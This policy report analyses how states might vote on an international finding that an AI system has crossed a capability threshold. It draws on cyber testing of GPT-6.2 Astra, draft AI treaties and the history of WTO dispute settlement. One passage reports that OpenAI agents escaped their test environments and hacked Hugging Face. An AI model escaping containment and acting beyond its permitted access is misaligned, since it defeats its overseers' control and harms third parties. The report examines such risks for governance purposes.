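# Voting rules for international decisions that an AI capability threshold has been crossed

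## What the vote decides and who would cast it

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which extra rules begin to apply to an AI system. AI companies already set such thresholds for their own models. Some proposed treaties would require member states to halt or restrict frontier training, the training of the most capable new models, once a system anywhere reached a certain threshold. A threshold that a treaty fixes in advance for this purpose is a *trigger*. The treaty also needs a way to establish that a system has reached the trigger. If the member states decide this, they vote on a *finding*, the formal decision that a system has reached it.

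As of December 2026, states do not vote on whether an AI capability threshold has been crossed, and no treaty in force provides for such a vote. Companies rate their own models, and national institutes test some of them. Some draft treaties include voting clauses. One provides for an executive council with five permanent and ten elected members, and this report uses that *fifteen-seat council* as its running example.

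### Why a crossing is a matter of judgment

The most recent judgment of this sort concerns hacking. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, sorts its models by cyber risk. It places a model at "Critical", the level above "High", if the model can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits (attacks through software flaws that nobody has yet fixed) of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. The second is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

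Almost every qualifying word there needs interpreting, including how many systems count as "many" and how good the defences must be before a target counts as "hardened". While GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out the Critical level. It definitively rated the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical at launch in November 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

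On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, published its own evidence in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that testers build as a target. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for a model to find. According to Constantin, the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold.

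That looks about as clear as a crossing is likely to get, but a government could still dispute it on several grounds. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not describe the version the public uses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. An unguarded network is arguably not a hardened one. Zero Energy is also a simulation, and the first half of OpenAI's definition requires real-world systems, so the result bears mainly on the second half. Looking at the same twelve runs, a government on the other side would answer that people find ways around safeguards and that a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whatever its owner permits.

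The choice of test also matters, because a delegation could quote whichever score suited its vote. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside evaluator that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, or 38%, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the release, lists three other scores for the model: 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, 39% on a version of it rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder benchmark.

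Negotiators could try to avoid this argument by writing one particular test into the treaty, but that trigger may be obsolete within a year. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, became the first to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By November two models were getting through the hardest range the institute had built, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unbeaten for a lot longer. If the treaty instead describes the ability in words, as OpenAI does, the voters have to decide what the words mean.

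### How evidence would reach the voters

The developer has the evidence first because nobody else has the model before release. Outside testers also need the developer's help to run it without safeguards. In the December case, OpenAI cooperated, and the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. A developer that expected the test to lead to a halt would have reasons to cooperate more slowly or offer a weaker version.

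A test institute comes next, and at present it would be a national one. The British institute, whose Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wrote the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is part of a UK government department. So one government's staff tested a foreign company's models, with the company's consent. The institute has said it expects to test frontier models from other laboratories in future. It is unclear how a Chinese developer would respond to such a request, or how an American developer would respond to one from a Chinese institute.

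The institute published its report 18 days after its testing ended and roughly two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. A body of states that relied on the published report for its vote would have begun its debate after the model's release.

There is no established route from the institute onwards. The closest is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from. The panel does publish on specific events. Around the opening of the General Assembly in September, it gave an account of how OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, as the Center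 on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes. But a finding that a threshold has been crossed would often have to rest on tests of an unreleased model rather than a report on a past incident.

At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems through which states could assess frontier capabilities themselves. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also backs stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before release. Until such arrangements exist, most states voting on a finding would have to take another government's or a company's word for what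 the test showed.

### Five rules and two errors

Five voting rules recur in proposals and in existing international bodies. They differ most visibly in how much power they give a single determined opponent.

| Rule | When a finding passes | What one opposed state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member present formally objects | Stop the finding by objecting |
| Qualified majority | A set share of votes above one half, such as two-thirds, is in favour | Look for allies: with a two-thirds rule on the fifteen-seat council, it needs five |
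| Weighted voting | The votes in favour reach a set total, and some states cast more votes than others | Depends on its weight; a heavy state may need few allies or none |
| Great-power veto | Enough members vote in favour and no veto holder votes against | Stop the finding alone if it holds a veto; otherwise look for allies |
| Reverse consensus | Always, unless every member present agrees to reject it | Very little: it must win over every other member, including the one that proposed the finding |

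A treaty can combine these voting rules, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority and giving some states a veto. Reverse consensus differs from the other rules in its *default outcome*, the result when voters reach no decision. A deadlock lets the finding stand, whereas under the usual form of the other rules it means there is no finding and training continues.

Under any voting rule, voters can make two kinds of error. One is a *false alarm*, where they find that a system has reached the trigger when it has not, and the other is a *missed crossing*, where the system has reached the trigger but they fail to find that it has. If states had voted on GPT-6.2 Astra in December, a false alarm would have meant halting training because of a test result that depended too much on the head start and the absence of defenders. A missed crossing would have meant asking for a cleaner test while a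 model with Critical abilities stayed in use and its developer trained the next one. A correct finding that comes months late does much of the harm of a missed crossing, so the rules should be compared on speed as well as accuracy.

The two errors harm different people. A false alarm first hurts the halted developers and their home states, which lose revenue and perhaps their lead. A missed crossing could harm anyone with a computer network, or anyone at all if the capability involves biological weapons. Two governments could therefore agree on what the test report shows and still vote differently, because they fear different errors. Requiring a larger majority makes false alarms less likely but missed crossings more likely.

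### The states that a halt would need

Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) calls the United States and China the two dominant players in AI development. They are the *leading developer states*, meaning the states that host the most capable developers. Any early finding would very probably concern a system from one of them. The *accused state* is the state whose developer's system is under examination, and the term does not imply wrongdoing.

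The US and Chinese governments both treat a strong position in AI as a national aim. The White House wants to shape global norms by keeping its technological lead, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has described China as a country that missed the industrial revolution, suffered a century of humiliation as a result and does not intend to miss this one (quoted in Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). A halt would hurt these two countries in a way that it would not hurt most other members.

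The states that host AI developers would also have to enforce the finding. A developer in California answers to American regulators and courts, and a developer in Hangzhou to Chinese ones. If the other members outvote the accused state and it refuses to act, the finding has no effect on the developer. If the treaty lets the accused state block the finding, the rule fails in the very case it was written for. No choice of majorities, weights or vetoes removes this problem.

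If a finding halted only the accused developer, the other leading developer state would gain from voting yes, whatever the evidence. If it halted frontier training everywhere, both would lose, and each might vote no to protect the other. The remaining states also have their own interests. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips as well as stronger institutions to manage risk. A government that hopes for access to American or Chinese systems has a reason not to vote against their makers.

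### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States rejects international control of AI. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for it, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a new global governance structure, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports. Domestically, the administration has relied on the companies. Executives signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation at a September meeting with Trump, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In June, however, a senior State Department official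 saw possible benefits in coordinating with allies on certain security threats.

China has taken a friendlier line towards shared governance. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", and that China wants technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight. Fu also insisted that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. None of this commits China to accepting a majority vote against a Chinese laboratory, or gives much reason to expect that it would. The two powers have begun a dialogue, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents, but that is some way short of a shared trigger.

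Other governments want more international oversight. More than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, calling for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments. Britain plans to seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027. Singapore has raised the idea of a UN framework convention, a broad treaty that would set principles and create institutions, as the UN's climate convention did. Such a treaty could lead to a voting body. But Balakrishnan, who raised the idea for Singapore, said in the same speech that it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. So even a government that favors new institutions is not proposing the halt that a finding would trigger.

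On 23 November, at the close of the Barbados summit, Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Letting states vote to stop AI training would go well beyond that request.

Of all these governments, Russia has come closest to naming a decision rule. Its deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that states should settle controls on AI at the national level and that international dialogue must rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency (尚 and 谭, 2026). If a treaty body required consensus for its findings, an objection from the United States or China alone would defeat one.

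## What draft AI treaties say about voting

Detailed voting clauses come from private researchers rather than governments. Two of the fullest sets are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks). Both date from 2025, and they take opposite approaches.

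*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be open to all states and would create an agency run by a fifteen-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) each have a seat. The full membership elects ten more states, spread across the world's regions, for two-year terms. Every council member has one vote and none has a veto. The quorum is two-thirds, or ten members. The council first seeks consensus, but if it reaches none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides.

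The second draft, from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets up a council with two members, the United States and China, which acts only when both agree. Each can also veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Other states can join the agreement, and the council may invite some of them to its debates, but they have no vote. The council could admit more members later, and as the clause is written, each new member would also get a veto.

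| Decision | Fifteen-seat draft | US–China draft |
|---|---|---|
| Most council business | Simple majority | Both members agree |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | Simple majority | Both members agree |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General, who heads the technical staff | Two-thirds | Both members agree |
| Exempting an activity from the training ban | Two-thirds | Technical body decides, unless a council member vetoes |
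| Allowing a mid-sized training run | Agency decides, and 30 days without a reply counts as approval | US and Chinese inspectors both approve in writing |
| Amending the treaty | No member state objects | Both council members agree |

The fifteen-seat draft requires two-thirds of the council to exempt a single activity, such as training self-driving cars, but only a simple majority to change the general training limit. This looks like an oversight. If all fifteen members voted, eight would be two votes short of granting an exemption but could raise the limit for everyone, provided the Director-General proposed it.

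Under the fifteen-seat draft, a change to voting procedures counts as an amendment, which any single member state can block. The majority required by the signed treaty would therefore be very hard to change.

### Why the two councils differ

The *If Anyone Builds It* draft treaty takes its agency's structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and its voting procedures from the International Atomic Energy Agency. It guarantees seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council because they were the original nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it argues would have failed without them as central partners. The five would not have the veto they hold in the Security Council.

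The drafters wrote for a world in which many governments already see superintelligence as a common danger, so they had less reason to worry that a superpower would lose a vote and ignore the result. They concede that governments might not want to give an international body this much authority, or might suspect that its most powerful members would control it. In their annotations, they mention an agreement between the United States and China alone as the alternative that would require each party to give up the least autonomy.

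Scher and colleagues develop that alternative in full. They argue that no agreement is viable without both countries, so decision-making power should reflect this from the start. They also argue that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve each change. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" made up of these two states. Neither draft uses weighted voting, which the research group Forethought has proposed.

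The argument about adaptability holds only while the two governments agree, because either one can block a proposal in the two-seat council. If the question were whether an American system had become too dangerous, the United States could block the proposal alone, whereas in a full fifteen-seat council it would need seven allies to vote it down. However, an outvoted United States might refuse to comply, unless the treaty relied on something like chips that follow only jointly signed rules.

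The US–China draft makes up for some of this outside the council. The technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments, and each government runs its own verification with its own intelligence services. Mid-sized training runs also need written approval from both countries' inspectors before they start, so either side can stop them by refusing. In the council, a refusal by either side instead blocks a new restriction. The same veto can therefore make the system very cautious or very permissive, depending on whether the two governments must agree to permit training or to prohibit it.

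### An emergency change in both drafts

Both drafts ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. They also contain almost the same emergency clause, which shows most clearly how the two councils would differ in practice.

Suppose researchers discover a training method that gets much more ability out of the same amount of computation. The Director-General decides that waiting would pose a security risk and lowers the limit tenfold, to 10²³ operations. The new limit applies immediately, without a vote, and governments must halt any training run that exceeds it. It expires after thirty days unless the council approves it.

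In the fifteen-seat council, no single state can end the change, but eight opposed states can if everyone votes. Six can also end it by staying away, because the remaining nine states are one short of a quorum.

The If Anyone Builds It draft is also unclear about how votes are counted. The treaty clause requires a majority of members "present and voting", but the annotations describe the requirement as a simple majority of council members. If seven members voted yes, five voted no and three abstained, the change would survive under the clause but lapse under the annotations. A real treaty would have to settle this, since a government that feared both the technology and the state that makes it might well abstain.

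In the US–China council, either government can end an emergency change by withholding its approval on day thirty, and may be able to end it sooner. One clause keeps an emergency change in force for thirty days, but another lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, and Scher and colleagues' draft does not specify which clause prevails. If the veto does, a government whose company had to stop a training run could cancel the new limit on the first day.

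Under both drafts, a change to the limit lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If the council is deadlocked, fails to meet or never considers the question, the limit returns to 10²⁴ operations. Opponents can therefore end the change without casting a vote, as long as they can keep the council from approving it in that time. This suits a government that mainly fears false alarms, because a mistaken restriction soon expires without the council's consent. It is much less suitable for a government that fears missed crossings, because the looser limit returns even if the danger is real and most members are still studying the evidence.

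Thirty days also gives a council little time to obtain and assess evidence. The British institute published its report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it finished testing. If a Director-General had acted on the day testing ended, a council that waited for the report would have had 12 days left to read it, consult governments and vote. Neither draft settles whether the Director-General could issue the same change again on day 31. If that were allowed, an emergency limit could continue indefinitely without the council's approval. The fifteen-seat council could respond by recalling the Director-General with a two-thirds vote, but in the US–China council a recall would need both governments to agree.

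Ordinary changes may work differently. According to MIRI, the technical body in the US–China draft can update most definitions and methods subject to the council's veto. On that reading, an ordinary change stands unless the United States or China objects, while an emergency change falls unless both approve. A government can therefore block an emergency change, but not an ordinary one, by staying silent. The agreement's own wording is less clear, because it has the technical body "propose" such changes and also provides that proposals fail without consensus. A drafter who wants to give two states a veto without letting them block by neglect could use the rule for ordinary changes in emergencies too.

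### How close this comes to a capability finding

A vote to move a computing limit is the nearest published equivalent of a vote that a capability threshold has been crossed. Under both drafts, the halt starts when the treaty takes effect. The limit of 10²⁴ operations was already below the frontier in 2025, when the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had used about three times as much. The United States and China would therefore accept most of the economic loss when they joined, and later votes would only adjust the limit. Under a treaty with a capability trigger, they could join with little immediate economic loss, but a single vote could later impose all of it. A government might therefore accept a simple majority for adjusting a limit but reject it for deciding that a capability threshold has been crossed.

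According to the If Anyone Builds It annotations, the drafters would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before its training is done, while operations are comparatively easy to count. Finke (2026) also argues, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that would hold up against people trying to get around them.

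Scher and colleagues also have a more basic objection to waiting for a dangerous capability to appear. Once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how companies train its successors, and controls on use are more intrusive. A finding based on tests like those of GPT-6.2 Astra would always come after such a system exists. This objection is strong if the first dangerous system could do irreversible harm, but weaker if the trigger is set well below that level. A government that refuses to halt training now might also agree to halt it later under stated conditions.

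Both drafts contain one judgment about capability. If monitoring of a permitted training run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", officials can order a pause until they consider it safe to continue. Neither draft requires member states to vote first. In the US–China version, the technical body gives the order, but either government could cancel it under the general veto clause. The fifteen-seat version gives this power to the agency as a whole and does not specify whether the council or the technical staff would use it, though that choice would be the most important one in a treaty with a capability trigger.

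### Proposals without a voting rule

Other proposals come closer to a capability decision but don't specify a voting rule. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil, sets the same limit of 10²⁴ operations. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, but the draft has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The states would later negotiate how to set up an agency that would take over the power to adjust the limit. They would settle disputes about the treaty's meaning through negotiation or other peaceful means.

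The same draft also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much computation they take. This ban depends on capability, but the draft assigns no body to decide whether a system has reached human level. States must report suspected cases to the UN Security Council. Disputed cases would therefore go to a body in which both leading developer states have a veto, although Miotti's treaty itself gives no state one.

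*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier ideas and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the proposal that most resembles a trigger. AI safety institutes like the British one would set a computing threshold, used only to select models for closer examination, and would audit the selected models during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that its development paused.

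Having the institutes make the finding instead of diplomats could make it faster and better informed. But the institutes belong to governments, and the proposal has no rule for disagreements between them. It also contains two different standards. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a model should not proceed while they are in doubt. But the duty to pause begins only when they determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the American institute thought a model was safe and the British one did not, the first standard would favor a pause and the second would let development continue.

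Unequal access to the model would make such a split harder to resolve. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own jurisdictions, and would then have to recognise each other's results. In that case, the main evidence about an American model would come from an American institute, and the other institutes would have to accept its conclusion or dispute it without having run the same tests.

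Drafters have also paid little attention to how states would decide to lift a halt. Under the plan Finke recommends, a new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the member states would then have to agree to them. Finke wants the states to make the final decision because some governments will take the risk more seriously than others and an independent body might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. If unanimous agreement seems unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of states whose consent is enough. If the states cannot agree on conditions, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. But the agreement is due to end after five years anyway, so a deadlock over extending it would apparently end the limits too.

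## Choosing what happens if states do not agree

Member states will often disagree over a finding, so the first thing to settle is whether disagreement lets training continue, as under consensus, or starts the halt, as under reverse consensus.

Suppose all fifteen council members attend and each votes yes or no. If between one and fourteen of them vote yes, the two rules produce opposite outcomes, even though no government has changed its mind about the evidence.

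| Rule | Yes votes a finding needs if all fifteen vote |
|---|---|
| Consensus | 15 |
| Two-thirds must vote to adopt it | 10 |
| A simple majority must vote to adopt it, or to reject it | 8 |
| Two-thirds must vote to reject it | 6 |
| Reverse consensus | 1 |

A negotiator therefore learns very little from a two-thirds requirement until the draft specifies which decision needs two-thirds. The default outcome matters less as the required majority approaches one half, and it makes no difference under a simple majority when every member votes yes or no. It matters again when members abstain. If seven of fifteen members vote yes, five vote no and three abstain, neither side has the eight votes needed for a majority of all members, so the default applies.

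The default also affects what governments and developers do before the vote. If training continues when states disagree, the accused state and its developer benefit from delay, whereas a default halt gives the developer good reason to produce its evidence quickly.

The argument for halting by default is that a missed crossing may cause permanent harm, while members can lift a mistaken halt, although the developer will not recover the lost months. The argument against is that one vote would be enough to sustain a finding, so a state whose own laboratories lag behind could propose one against a rival every few months and sustain each by itself. Reverse consensus is probably tolerable only if a finding has to start from something that a lone state cannot produce, such as an independent report.

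Milder forms of this reversal include the EU's reversed majority vote on deficits, weapons inspections that proceed unless voted down, and the snapback of sanctions on Iran. The World Trade Organization has used the full version the longest, and one of its members has shown how to disable it.

### Blocked reports under GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) set the rules for much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. When one member accused another of breaking the rules, a small panel usually heard the case and wrote a report. The report took effect only if the members, including the losing state, adopted it by consensus. In 1988 the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, conceded that this made a party "both judge and jury in its own case" (Lamp 2025, *Arrested norm development*).

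The WTO secretariat's history *GATT disputes* (2018) lists 136 reports, of which members adopted 96 (71%). Of the other 40, the losing state blocked 28, and nine never came up for adoption. Blocking may have been more common than the figure of 28 suggests, because according to Lamp, members sometimes kept a report off the agenda when they knew it would fail.

An adoption rate of 71% is surprisingly high given that every loser had a veto. But in the final years, from 1990 to 1995, members adopted only 11 of 27 reports. The rate also depended heavily on who had lost. Based on the secretariat's figures, 19 of the 35 reports on complaints against the EEC remained unadopted, compared with 13 of 40 for the United States and 8 of 61 for all other members together. Consensus worked tolerably well for most countries but much worse for the two largest traders, so a consensus rule for AI findings would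 probably fail with the leading developer states.

Some blocked reports were eventually adopted. In June 1989 the United States blocked, for the fifth time, a report against its procedures for patent disputes over imported goods, according to Raghavan's *U.S. Blocks Adoption of Panel Ruling Against Its Trade Law* (1989). The WTO now lists that report as adopted. A losing state could also have support from other states. In October 1993 the European Community was still holding up a report on its banana imports, with support from African, Caribbean and Pacific countries that had preferential access to its market, the trade news service SUNS (1993) reported. Governments that depend on American or Chinese AI systems might similarly support the United States or China in blocking a decision.

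### What the 1994 agreement changed

The United States blocked reports itself, but it also objected when other countries did so and threatened them with unilateral trade sanctions. In response, members agreed in 1994 to the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, which created the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all members. The committee normally decides by consensus, but under four articles a proposal passes unless there is a consensus against it. Trade lawyers call this rule "negative consensus".

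| Article | Decision | What happens unless all members present agree otherwise | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Setting up a panel | The complaining state gets its panel | The meeting after the one where the request first appears on the agenda |
| 16.4 | Adopting a panel report | The report takes effect, unless a party appeals | 60 days after the report goes to members |
| 17.14 | Adopting an appeal report | The report takes effect and the parties must accept it | 30 days after the report goes to members |
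| 22.6 | Authorising retaliation | The winning state may suspend trade concessions, with arbitration if the loser disputes the amount | 30 days after the loser's time to comply runs out |

The committee can reject a report only if no member at the meeting formally objects to rejecting it. The state that won the case can therefore block rejection by attending and objecting. The other members cannot outvote it, because the committee does not count votes. Lamp calls rejection "a virtually impossible proposition". By June 2003 members had adopted 89 panel and appeal reports, 77 of which found at least one violation, according to a WTO negotiating paper. GATT members took almost five decades to adopt 96.

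A single objection can still cause a short delay at the start. On 24 November 2026, Brazil requested a panel on new American duties and the United States blocked it, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil repeats the request, an American objection will no longer be enough to block the panel. Waiting one meeting hardly matters in a tariff dispute, but an AI developer could release its model during a similar delay.

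Two states that would rather settle can also ask the committee to wait. At the same November meeting, China and Türkiye got a report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles delayed until 17 December. Such delays are sensible in trade, where the dispute mostly concerns the two parties. Under an AI treaty, however, the United States and China might agree to shelve a report that alarmed everyone else. A drafter could prevent this by allowing any member to bring a report up for adoption and to refuse a postponement.

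### How one member emptied the appeals body

The 1994 agreement also gave losing states a right of appeal to a new Appellate Body. It has seven seats, and three of its members hear each case. Appointing members requires ordinary consensus because it is not among the four decisions in the table.

From 2017 the United States withheld the consensus needed to appoint members to the WTO Appellate Body. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, a background note from Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes how members' terms ended without replacements until only one member was left by December 2019. The body needs three members to hear an appeal, so it could no longer hear any. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

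Article 16.4 made the vacancies more damaging. Once a party appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete, and an appeal with no members to hear it is never completed. A losing state can therefore leave the report without legal effect indefinitely by filing a notice of appeal, which lawyers call an appeal "into the void". The reverse consensus rule is still in the treaty, but the report never reaches the meeting where the rule would apply.

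States that lose WTO disputes have, in effect, recovered the veto they had under GATT, because they can appeal to an Appellate Body that has no members. The WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) counted 25 disputes with pending appeals at the end of 2022. By December 2024 there were 31, according to Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*. Panama appealed after losing to Costa Rica over food imports, which effectively ended the case, Trade Law Daily reported. In November 2025 the EU, which wants the Appellate Body restored, appealed a ruling in a case that Indonesia had brought over steel duties, according to Bahamas Trade Info's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* (2025). In February 2026 the United States, which was keeping the body empty, appealed a ruling on its own tax credits, according to Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals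 to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*.

At the meeting of 24 November 2026, Colombia spoke for 132 members, about four-fifths of the WTO, and proposed for the 102nd time that the organisation start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. With that much support, it would not be hard to reach any qualified majority under discussion for an AI treaty, but under consensus one objection is enough to block a proposal. Wider reform is also slow. In October, a two-day session of the General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial conferences, produced no decisions on it (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

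The two defaults sometimes apply in the same meeting. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US in olives*, a meeting summary on a Shanghai university's website, describes one example. The EU obtained permission to retaliate against American duties on olives, a decision the United States could not have blocked alone. Later in the meeting, appointments came up for the 93rd time, and a single American objection was enough to block them.

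Governments still use what remains of the WTO's dispute system. They started 13 disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). Comerma (2026) argues in *Litigating Rivalry* that rival powers now use cases partly to bargain with each other, which would explain why states keep filing them. Some losing states also still comply. After members adopted a report on Colombia's duties on frozen fries in November 2025, Colombia told them it had removed the measures at fault. So the system still settles disputes when the losing state is willing to comply, much as GATT did. An AI treaty cannot rely on that, since the accused state will be least willing when the most money is at stake.

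### The American complaint

The United States argues that the Appellate Body created obligations that WTO members had never negotiated, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative says that limits on the rulings matter because they protect the country from rules that Congress has not approved. The office says this concern has persisted across administrations.

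Under GATT, a government that thought a panel had invented an obligation could refuse to adopt the report. Automatic adoption removed that check. In its 1988 paper criticising self-judging, the EEC had already called it "equally illogical" to make states accept interpretations they had never agreed to.

As a substitute, the negotiators allowed members to correct a ruling they dislike by adopting a binding interpretation of the treaty with a three-quarters majority. Lamp found that members have never done this in thirty years. In practice, they have insisted on consensus for interpretations, as they have for everything else. The United States is partly responsible. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator at the time, told Lamp that it had wanted the clause to be unusable because it feared that developing countries would use it to unpick the agreement.

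That weakens the American position politically, but the objection to the design still stands. A ruling took effect if even one member supported it, but correcting it required nearly all members to agree. Lamp thinks the members' failure to correct rulings contributed as much to the crisis as any overreach by the judges. This seems right, since a bad ruling is a smaller problem if it can be corrected.

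The imbalance would be more serious for an AI finding. If a halt starts by reverse consensus and the treaty also requires consensus to lift it, any one member could keep the halt in place indefinitely after a false alarm. A treaty that makes a finding easy to adopt therefore needs a realistic way to withdraw it, perhaps by a simple majority vote based on new test results.

The Appellate Body also faced a smaller dispute over deadlines. It had 90 days to finish each case and sometimes needed longer. Until 2011 it asked the parties for permission, but Lamp points out that this meant the loser could veto the report by refusing. After 2011 it missed the deadline without asking, which became another American grievance. Testers of AI systems will also sometimes need longer, so the treaty should give them a fixed extension or let someone other than the accused state grant one.

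### Two ways round the blockage

Some lawyers think the WTO's members could end the deadlock over appointing judges with a vote. The 1994 Understanding requires the Dispute Settlement Body to decide by consensus, but the WTO's founding agreement allows the General Council to vote when consensus fails. Pieter Jan Kuijper, Jennifer Hillman and Ernst-Ulrich Petersmann were among the first to discuss letting the General Council appoint the judges by majority. Pan argues that this would be lawful because an international organisation's founding document should be read in a way that keeps the organisation working.

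Few governments support appointing Appellate Body judges by majority vote. Its legality is uncertain, and members worry that a contested vote would end the practice of consensus that protects each of them. Some would also lose leverage for reforms they want. Pan suggests appointing fewer than seven judges, to signal that the vote is an emergency measure. Even so, the United States might try to block the Appellate Body's budget and refuse to take part in its cases. Lamp notes that the WTO has never taken any decision by a contested vote. A majority clause offers little protection if members are afraid to use it, so an AI treaty should make voting the ordinary way to appoint its experts from the start.

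The other workaround is voluntary. In April 2020 a group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, agreeing to take appeals between themselves to arbitrators. The Dispute Settlement Body does not have to adopt the arbitrators' awards, so nobody can block them there. By December 2024 the arrangement had 54 participants, 27 of them EU countries. China has backed it, but the United States has not joined. The arrangement is therefore useful between governments that already accept independent rulings, but it does nothing about a respondent that rejects them. An equivalent for AI could likewise leave out the state with the dangerous model, even if every careful state joined.

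### Where the contest would move in an AI treaty

A government that cannot block a finding at the final vote will try to influence the earlier steps, above all who writes the report and who appoints the writers.

The WTO's panels show that a treaty can protect those steps. Under Article 8 of the Understanding, the secretariat proposes panelists to the two sides. If they have not agreed within 20 days of the panel's creation, either side can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose, and the Director-General must do so within 10 days. Neither side can therefore keep a panel empty, and panels are still issuing reports in 2026. The Appellate Body has been empty for six years because it had no such fallback for appointments.

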